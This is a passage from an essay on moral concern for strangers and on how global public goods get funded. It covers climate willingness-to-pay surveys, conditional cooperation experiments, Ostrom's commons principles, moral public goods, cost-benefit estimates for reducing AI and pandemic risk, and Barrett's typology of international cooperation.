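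The abolition of slavery fits this account. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and the last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. But critics doubt that the circle has grown steadily. The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *The Narrowing Circle* that Singer's history leaves out those who have lost moral standing, such as the ancestors and gods to whom many societies once felt strong duties. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that concern has widened, but they argue that this widening depends on favourable conditions and that concern can shrink when people feel threatened. If they are right, concern for outsiders may be weakest in a crisis, when countries most need to cooperate.

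The Global Universalism Survey finds that 80-year-olds give strangers 4.7 percentage points less than 20-year-olds do. This could mean that each generation is more universalist than the last, or that people become less universalist as they age, so a survey from a single period cannot show whether concern has grown. Education and city life are associated with more universalism in rich Western countries but with less in poorer ones.

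People also differ in which groups they treat equally, so a single expanding circle is too simple a picture of moral concern. Western Europeans treat compatriots and foreigners relatively equally. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East are more even-handed between groups within their own country than between compatriots and foreigners. The correlation between universalism within a country and universalism towards foreigners is only 0.32, so somebody who treats friends and strangers alike may still strongly favour compatriots over foreigners.

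Attitudes also predict behaviour only weakly. People who divided the money equally were only about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing. Universalists were more favourable to immigrants in their country, but not significantly more favourable to immigrants in their own neighbourhood. Cappelen and colleagues found that most links between a country's universalism and its policies, including foreign aid and environmental protection, were not statistically significant.

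Singer could accept much of this, because he has long complained that affluent people do far too little for the distant poor. His claim is about what people are beginning to recognise, so their failure to act on it does not refute him. The survey's moral question is more relevant to that claim. When asked what was right, people gave the more distant person about 37 per cent of the money. Most people seem to accept that they owe strangers something, but they think they owe their family and friends more.

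## What people will pay for global goals

The Global Universalism Survey did not measure how much of their own income people would give up for a global goal. The best evidence on this is about climate change, because researchers have asked people in most of the world's countries the same question about it.

### One per cent of income

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre and colleagues, 2024) draws on Gallup interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 129,902 people in 125 countries. Gallup asked them whether they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Of those who answered, 69 per cent said yes and another 6 per cent said they would give a smaller amount. A majority said yes in 114 of the 125 countries, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

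People in richer countries were less willing, with 62 per cent saying yes in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth. This reduces the amount that could be raised, because 1 per cent of income is a far larger sum in a rich country.

The interviewers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would say yes. The average guess was 43, and each country's average was too low. Only about 30 per cent of people thought at least half of their compatriots would be willing.

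| Country | Said they would give 1 per cent | Average guess about compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| China | 81 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Germany | 68 per cent | 40 per cent |
| India | 64 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Japan | 49 per cent | 24 per cent |
| United States | 48 per cent | 33 per cent |
| World | 69 per cent | 43 per cent |

People can tell an interviewer they would give money without having to give any, so the researchers compared answers with donations in an earlier survey of about 2,000 Americans. Each person divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and the researchers paid out some of these choices. Those who had said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated $81 (43 per cent) more than the others.

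The answers are therefore only a weak guide to behaviour. The same figures imply that people who had refused to give 1 per cent still donated about $190, so the question doesn't reliably separate those who will pay from those who won't. Sharing out an unexpected $450 is also much easier than giving up part of one's pay every month. A household earning $60,000 would lose $600 a year for as long as the scheme lasted.

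*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes later experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues in Germany and the United States. In one, 37 per cent of participants said they were willing to donate 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF. When the researchers gave them the chance, 4 per cent did.

Tiede warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because more people might have paid if they'd had more time to decide and could have chosen where the money went. Also, someone who donates to WWF pays whether or not anyone else does, while someone who says yes to Gallup may be imagining a scheme in which everyone pays. Neither question shows what people would do if they knew that others were paying too.

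### Conditional cooperators

A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes if they expect others to. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, devised a way to count such people. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens worth real money. A student could keep a token or put it into a shared project that paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each token in the project was worth 1.6 tokens to the group, but the student who contributed it lost 0.6.

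The students first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Then they filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. In each group, the researchers picked one student at random and set that student's contribution from the table, so a careless entry could cost money. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation, and a selfish student should have written 0 in every row.

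| Type of player | Number out of 44 | What they wrote in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 (50 per cent) | Gave more when others gave more |
| Free-rider | 13 (30 per cent) | Gave nothing, whatever others gave |
| Hump-shaped | 6 (14 per cent) | Roughly matched others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less |
| Other | 3 (7 per cent) | One always gave a single token; two had no clear pattern |

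Only four students matched the others' contributions exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias.

Forty-four Swiss students are a small and unusual sample. Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia and, in a 2009 paper, reported a similar share of conditional cooperators to the one Fischbacher and colleagues had found, though the mix of other types differed.

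For a conditional cooperator, the game is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation depends on trust, which free-riders can destroy. Suppose that 70 per cent of a large group match the average contribution they expect, and the other 30 per cent give nothing. If everyone first expects 10 tokens, the matchers give 10 and the average is 7. In the next round the matchers give 7 and the average is 4.9. By the fifth round the average is below 2, although nobody has become more selfish and the matchers would have happily kept giving 10 if they had expected others to do the same.

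Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated experiments of this kind. They conclude that free-riding will be widespread when people deal with one another anonymously, even if most of them are conditional cooperators. Players in their experiment could not identify or fine free-riders.

### How false pessimism lowers contributions

A group of conditional cooperators can also fail without any free-riders, if its members wrongly believe that the others won't pay. They hold back, see that contributions are low, take this as proof that the others don't care, and hold back again. Psychologists call this mistaken belief about others pluralistic ignorance.

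The 125-country survey allows a rough estimate of how much people's willingness to pay falls because they underestimate their compatriots' willingness. People whose guess about their compatriots was one percentage point higher were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the average guess from 43 per cent to the actual 69 would raise willingness by about 12 points, to 81 per cent. The guess of 69 would then be too low, and raising it to 81 would add another 5 or 6 points, and so on, until guesses and willingness met at about 91 per cent.

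That calculation is probably far too hopeful, because people's own willingness to pay may also shape their guesses about others. Those who are willing may simply assume that others are too, in which case changing their guess would do little to change their own willingness.

The mistake could do harm even if it didn't change how ordinary people behave. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) found that people who attended the assembly in 2024 made the same mistake. A delegate who thinks voters will refuse to pay for something has less reason to negotiate for it.

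### Does correcting the mistake help?

The most encouraging experiment comes from the team that ran the global survey. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,000 American adults in April 2021. One group learned that 62 per cent of Americans try to fight global warming, and another that 79 per cent think people should try. A third group learned neither fact. Everyone then divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. The first fact raised donations by $12, or 4.7 per cent, and the second by $16, or 6.3 per cent. Both also increased support for climate policies, and the effects were largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

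Other researchers have mostly found less:

- Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and told some of them how many of their compatriots believe that humans contribute to climate change. Those who already believed it became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion to strangers, but no more willing to change how they lived.
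- Fang and Innocenti, in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed videos to 2,688 Americans. Support for a carbon tax rose and then faded within months, and donations did not rise at all. A video that both corrected people's beliefs and explained the tax did have one lasting effect, a fall of more than 20 per cent in strong opposition.
- In the experiment reported in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, people who had overestimated support for a carbon tax donated less once they knew the truth. Participants did become readier to attend discussions of climate policy with their peers.
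- Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income. More of them then said that they would donate, but Milligan reports no obvious effect on what they actually gave.

The messages varied across these experiments, and a single message on a screen is a weak treatment. Still, the results show fairly clearly that learning that others agree with them changes what people say more readily than how much they pay, and any change in payment is small.

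Tiede's team also questions how pessimistic people really are. Their participants guessed that 23 per cent of others had donated to WWF, when only 4 per cent had. According to *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, an earlier version of the study, this may be partly because people who are unsure of a proportion tend to guess towards the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. If so, people underestimate how many others say they would contribute but overestimate how many do, and a conditional cooperator who learned both true figures might well give less.

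Conditional cooperation can still help people raise money for a global goal, but conditional cooperators seem to need to see others pay, or to have some guarantee that others will. A poll cannot provide either.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Global goals can involve millions of lives, but people often offer barely more money when more is at stake. This is called scope insensitivity, and the best-known example comes from a study that William Desvousges and colleagues published in the early 1990s. They asked separate groups how much their household would pay to prevent migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

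Households would apparently pay almost as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. A limited budget could explain why they wouldn't pay a hundred times as much for the larger number, but not why they would pay so little extra. One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and offer an amount that seems decent for that bird, however many birds there are. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of having helped.

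Defenders of such surveys blamed the wording of the question, which described the three numbers as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population, all of which sound small. The economist Richard Carson reviewed similar studies in 1997 and found that in most of them people offered significantly more for a larger benefit. His findings are evidence that people don't ignore scale altogether, though a significant increase can still be far from proportionate.

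Some psychologists argue that compassion shrinks as the number of victims grows. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and colleagues reported in 2014 that sympathy and donations were greatest for a single child in need and could begin to fall with the second. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate part of $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one girl from Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

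Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment behind the second result with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they had found no support for the effect. It seems safest to conclude that people's generosity rises much more slowly than the number of people in need, and to leave open whether it ever falls. Even this slower rise is a problem for funding pandemic prevention through private donations, since a disaster that would kill a hundred million people will not attract a hundred times the money of one that would kill a million. Governments can do better, because officials can count lives and compare costs even if their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

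### Aid and donations

Foreign aid shows what governments spend on people in other countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) that 34 donors gave $174.3 billion in aid that year, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent.

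Total aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, from 0.34 per cent of national income in 2024. OECD (2026) calls this the largest annual drop on record and expects a further fall of 5.8 per cent in 2026. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the decline, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before.

Even these figures overstate what donors spend on distant strangers. About 13 per cent of the aid paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including aid from European Union institutions. That was more than all of sub-Saharan Africa received, and Ukraine's donors had strong reasons of their own for wanting it to survive.

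Yet aid had grown by 32.7 per cent between 2019 and 2023, through a pandemic and a war, before falling sharply over the next two years. People's concern for foreigners is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The swings probably have more to do with budgets and who holds office, so aid is a poor measure of what citizens would accept.

Private donations are closer to individual choice. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that $33.02 billion, or about 5 per cent of the total, went to international affairs. Americans gave more than four times as much to religion. Ainsworth's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) explains that the international affairs category covers American charities that describe themselves as working in that field, so the 5 per cent is approximate. A church that pays for a clinic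 in Kenya would normally count under religion. The total also includes gifts from foundations and companies.

Ainsworth suggested in July 2025 that American donors might soon give more aid than their government. On these figures they did so that same year, because official American aid fell to $29.0 billion. But donors' international giving rose by only 1.4 per cent after inflation, far too little to make up for the government cutting its aid by more than half.

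### Support for global taxes

The difference between a tax and a donation should matter to conditional cooperators, because everyone who agrees to a tax knows that others must pay it too. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch studied support for such taxes in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), using surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries and more detailed surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

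The detailed surveys described a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would have to buy permits to pollute, and the proceeds would fund a small basic income for every adult on Earth. The researchers told respondents that the typical person in their country would lose money, but about three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans still supported the plan.

To check whether people were only trying to look generous, the researchers showed them a list of policies and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Only some of the lists included the global plan, so the difference in average counts between the two groups measured support for it without anyone having to reveal their own view. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a petition for the plan.

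None of these people had to pay, and none had heard opponents campaign against the plan, so a real vote might go differently. But the results fit the laboratory evidence better than the donation figures do. Someone who gives nothing to WWF may still vote for a tax that costs them more than the donation would, if everyone else has to pay it too.

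## How narrow motives can serve a global goal

No world government can tax countries, but countries deal with one another again and again, and each can stop cooperating with one that cheats.

### When cheating costs more than it gains

In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a retaliator never cooperates again with a player who has defected. Write R for what each player gets when both cooperate, T for what a cheat gets from a cooperating partner, and P for what each gets when both defect. A cheat gains an extra T − R now and loses R − P in every later round. If w is the chance that each round leads to another, the players can expect w ÷ (1 − w) later rounds. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

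(R − P) × w ÷ (1 − w) ≥ T − R, which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With the payoffs Skyrms uses, T is 4, R is 3 and P is 2, so the chance of another round must be at least one half. Impatience has the same effect as a low chance of meeting again. A government that values next year's benefits at 40 per cent of this year's would cheat in this game even if it expected to play for ever.

The condition is easier to meet in the earlier example of 100 countries that can each pay 10 to give every country a benefit of 1. A country that stops paying gains 9 once. If the others then stop too, it loses 90 in every later round, so it should keep paying if the chance of another round is at least 1 in 11.

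But countries have little reason to believe the threat. When one country stops contributing, the other 99 lose only 1 each. To punish that country, they would each have to give up the 89 they still gain every round. They would be tempted to forgive, and a country that expects forgiveness can cheat safely, so a treaty needs penalties that hurt the punishers less.

The condition also assumes that players notice cheating immediately. If they need several rounds to notice, the cheat collects the higher payoff in each of them. In the two-player game, the required chance of another round rises from 50 per cent to 79 per cent when detection takes three rounds, and to 87 per cent when it takes five. A cheat who gains a decisive lead need not fear retaliation in later rounds, which is one reason monitoring would matter so much in an AI pause.

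### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had solved problems of this kind for themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have long settled irrigation disputes at a weekly water court.

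Ostrom found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share. The right-hand column shows what happens to each one when the users are states.

| Principle | In a village | Among states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the pasture | Nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | Winter feed limits the number of cows | Countries disagree about what is fair |
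| Users can help change the rules | Villagers vote | Governments negotiate, and any of them can refuse |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Neighbours can count the cows | Satellites reveal some activities but not others |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A first offence brings a light fine | A country can refuse to pay, or leave |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A local court meets every week | Cases can take years and usually need both sides' consent |
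| Freedom to organise | The state lets villagers make their own rules | No higher authority interferes, but none helps either |
| Layers of organisation in large systems | Groups on each canal join a wider federation | National and regional bodies can each enforce a part |

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles overall. The evidence weakens the claim that cooperation needs a ruler, because the villagers did most of the monitoring and fining themselves.

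But Ostrom's main cases were small. Each involved between 50 and 15,000 people in a single country, who depended heavily on the resource and could not easily leave it. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues listed what makes global resources harder to manage. There are more participants, they have less in common, and conditions change faster. International rules usually bind only those who agree to them. And with only one planet, people cannot try out a rule in one place and move elsewhere if it fails.

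The forum essay *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There* argues that reciprocity keeps producing small groups inside any larger one, and that these can undermine it. Two people who have helped each other before find it easier to cooperate again than to start with a stranger. The essay concludes that a world without strong competing groups might have to give up long-term partnerships and even leadership. But global goals don't require such a world. Ostrom's larger systems were built out of smaller groups, and countries can prevent a pandemic together while remaining rivals in trade.

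### Moral public goods

Reciprocity requires only that people care about themselves. Most people also care a little about strangers, and a very small amount of concern can be enough if many people share it.

Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on a common cause, such as ending extreme poverty, a hundred-thousandth as much as a dollar they keep. If only one person gives a dollar, that person loses a dollar and gets a thousandth of a cent's worth of satisfaction. If all of them give a dollar, the cause receives $1 million, which is worth $10 to each of them. Everyone comes out $9 ahead by their own standards, without having become more generous.

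Christiano (2020) named this kind of outcome in *Moral public goods*. The paper's example is a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he gives any one peasant a millionth of the weight he gives himself. A dollar does a peasant about 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble. Giving a dollar away is therefore worth one cent to him, so he keeps it. But a one-dollar tax on every noble gives the peasants $1,000. That is worth $10 to him and costs him $1, so he votes for the tax.

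The number of contributors needed depends on how much each one cares about the common cause. If people value money for the cause at one hundred-thousandth of money for themselves, it is worth funding once more than 100,000 people pay, so a national tax in a small country would be enough. If they value it at only a billionth, more than a billion people would have to pay, which would require an agreement between countries. International agreement can matter even when national taxes are worthwhile. In Christiano's example, people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world. Each country acting alone might then send 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, although everybody would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 per cent.

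Agreement does not remove the temptation to free-ride. In the million-person example, someone who keeps the dollar still gets almost the full $10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines whether voluntary contracts could solve this. The obvious candidate is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, a single refusal voids it. If 90 per cent is enough, a signature matters only if it is the one that reaches the target. Otherwise, the signer either pays for something that would have happened anyway or changes nothing.

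In Forethought's model of 1,000 people, each signer stands to get $9 worth of good for $1, and the pledge succeeds about one time in three. If the gain stays the same, success is less likely in larger groups. For the million people above, the model implies that each person has about an 88.9 per cent chance of signing. The pledge would then fall some 11,000 signatures short of its target, and chance would change the total by only a few hundred.

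Real people might do better than the calculating people in the model, because conditional cooperators would sign more readily. Still, Forethought found similar faults in other voluntary schemes. It also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-off scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Forethought concludes that the best available method is still for a government to tax people for causes they vote for.

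### Do people really have such preferences?

One reader of Christiano's essay doubted that people truly want a world without poverty. If they did, the reader argued, governments would coordinate on foreign aid as they do on pollution and arms control. Perhaps people give to see themselves as good, in which case it makes sense to give without coordinating. The reader later admitted to having forgotten the World Bank, and somebody else pointed out the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Both are evidence that governments try to coordinate, but only four countries exceeded the target in 2025, which gives the objection some force.

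Forethought raises another difficulty. The argument depends on people spending more on a good cause when each dollar they give brings in many more. They may instead set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes, whatever it achieves, in which case coordination would not raise their spending. Forethought thinks people usually behave this way today, which fits the survey in which households offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. The surveys of global taxes are more encouraging, since most people supported a plan they knew would cost the typical person in their country money.

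Loyalty to a smaller group can also divert the money. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation 100 times as much as one spent on the world. A fund shared by a billion compatriots would then be worth ten times as much to them as a fund shared by ten billion people everywhere. A mechanism that could pay for pandemic prevention could also pay for an army. Widespread support doesn't make a cause good, either. Forethought gives the example of people who coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively.

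A world of many countries may even be the worst starting point. Forethought finds that if extra private spending brings people less and less benefit, the common cause gets the least money when wealth is spread among many people who cannot coordinate. In its examples, a single ruler usually spends more on the common cause, because one person's private wants are satisfied sooner. Many people who can coordinate usually spend the most.

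### The family's own stake

Preventing a catastrophe may not call for even this much altruism, since it also protects people's own families.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates the strength of this motive in dollars. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per head, about $85,000. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

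How much society should spend on reducing AI risk depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones calculates the best amount without giving any weight to future generations. The central case assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from AI over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount is 15.8 per cent of output every year for a decade. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, although it was zero in a third of them.

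These percentages look much too high for the assumptions behind them. In the central case, spending a year's output, or $85,000 a person, lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, which is less than it costs. The model seems to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. Jones's basic point still holds, since people have strong selfish reasons to want the risk gone, but the case for large spending depends on finding cheaper ways to reduce it.

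Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think cheaper ways exist. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years. Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes vaccine research, early detection of new diseases and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

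That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million a life and a steep discount for the delay, they estimate the benefit at $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The weakest part of the estimate is the 0.1-point reduction, which they judged rather than measured. The programme would fail their test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, though they think 0.5 points is more likely. Their case for pandemic prevention is firmer, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have struck about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

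Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on distant generations partly because that argument would require policies that voters would reject. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, governments should impose crushing burdens on the living to reduce the risk of that loss even slightly.

Even so, safety is a public good, even when everyone has a selfish interest in it. Divided among 330 million Americans, the programme costs about $1,200 each and brings each of them about $2,000 in safety. Someone who paid $1,200 alone would buy themselves far less than a cent's worth of safety. Shulman and Thornley concede that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest". Countries face the same problem. A measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures above, but worthwhile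 for a group of countries that shared the bill.

### The case for hurrying

Self-interest can also count against caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people now alive, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40.

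The choice looks different if people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of the launch, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The table applies the formula to some examples.

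| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 5 per cent | Wait if it starts at 20 per cent | Wait if it starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | None | None |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

People who cared only about their own expected lifespan would accept very large risks when safety research is slow. Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and found it worrying, because it is rational for selfish actors to accept riskier gambles than it is for humanity as a whole.

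Concern for relatives does not clearly change when people would want AI to be launched. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry for hers, and Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out. Age and health matter more, because people who are old or ill have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. Members of the same family can therefore have opposite interests.

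The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. Bostrom also grants that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could make a 50-year wait worthwhile. Giving less weight to distant years also usually lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be far better than life today. Most of Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years to test it. In a forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that looking only at existing people is the correct stance.

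Jones and Bostrom are less opposed than they seem. Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer, while Bostrom asks when to launch it. Faster safety research helps in both analyses because it allows an earlier launch at a lower risk. Narrow self-interest therefore supports joint spending on AI safety more clearly than it supports a long pause. Pandemic prevention involves no such conflict between safety and speed, because an earlier pandemic wouldn't extend anyone's life, as earlier AI might.

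### Leaving something for later players

People who have not been born cannot return a favour or punish a cheat, so repeated play gives nobody a reason to protect them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would protect future players anyway. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. Each group had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

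Although 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of ten units, only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group survived the first, and none was left by the fourth. A few greedy players did most of the damage. If 68 per cent of people cooperate, a random group of five will consist entirely of cooperators only about 15 per cent of the time, and one player who takes 20 units can ruin a pool that the other four tried to save.

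Hauser and colleagues then let groups vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everybody received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. A selfish player would still have voted to take everything, so the vote worked only because most players cared somewhat about those who came next. When 68 per cent of players are cooperators, they form a majority in about 81 per cent of random groups. Voting also raised their share to 88 per cent, probably because players no longer had to fear that others would take more while they held back. At that share, almost every group has a cooperative majority.

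People rarely know exactly where a real tipping point lies. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game with a limit of 40 units and told some players only that it lay between 30 and 50. In that version, groups that voted refilled the pool 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent for groups that did not vote.

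The stakes in the later game were tiny, since no player could win more than a dollar from the pool. Voters also chose the amount directly, whereas citizens usually elect politicians to decide for them. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit, so that players had to give up more to save the pool, voting groups saved it less often.

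Voting also failed when it did not bind everyone. In another version, three players had to follow their own vote while the other two took whatever they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five. Hauser and colleagues compare such partial votes to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A majority of countries cannot force the rest to join a treaty, so international agreements usually begin with some countries unbound.

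## Why some global goals have been reached

Governments have reached a few global goals even though no vote could bind them all. They wiped out smallpox and ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Other goals have been much harder to reach, partly because they require different things of each country.

### Five kinds of global goal

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five kinds in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table follows the version that AI Impacts (2016) reproduces.

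| Kind of goal | Example | Each country's incentive | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Often strong enough for one country to pay alone | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Strong if all the others succeed, weak if any fails | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change | Weak, because others' cuts help it anyway | Yes |
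| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | To keep the option while others give it up | Yes |
| Common standard | Rules for building oil tankers | To do what most others do | No, once enough countries take part |

A single country could protect everyone by deflecting an asteroid, and Barrett argues in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* that it would gladly pay to do so, because its own survival would be worth far more than the cost. Americans likewise paid for the research behind the polio vaccines for their own benefit, and the whole world now uses them. Vaccines for tropical diseases are harder to fund because no rich country suffers enough from those diseases to pay alone. *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book, points out that when several countries could each afford to act, each may wait for another to do it.

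To eradicate a disease, every country must eliminate it. If the disease survives anywhere, it can spread again, so all countries must keep vaccinating. The last country with the disease can gain a great deal by eliminating it, which makes eradication an assurance game. But a willing country may be too poor or too unstable to do its part. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox if it had to start now.

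AI Impacts applied the classification to superintelligence and identified two kinds of goal. Working out how to control such a system is a single best effort, because every country could use a solution that one country found. Not using the system to dominate other countries requires mutual restraint, and countries that fear a rival won't hold back could start a race in which they take less care over safety.

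Negotiators can sometimes turn a goal that is hard to enforce into one that is easier to enforce. Oil tankers used to carry ballast water in their oil tanks and flush the oily water into the sea. Governments first tried to limit how much oil each ship released, but they could not monitor or enforce the limits. In the 1970s a new treaty required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which are easy to check. Ports could turn away ships without them, so the more countries adopted the standard, the more a shipowner lost by ignoring it. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the treaty covered almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage by 2003, and compliance was perfect.

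### A treaty with only three members

When a goal depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, most countries may stay out of a treaty even if its members always keep their word. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple model to explain why.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting a unit of pollution costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that cut alone would lose 1.5, so none cuts alone. Countries may join a treaty whose members decide together whether to cut. Two members would not cut, because each would get a benefit of only 2 at a cost of 2.5, but three would, because each would get a benefit of 3.

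| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not cut) | 0 |
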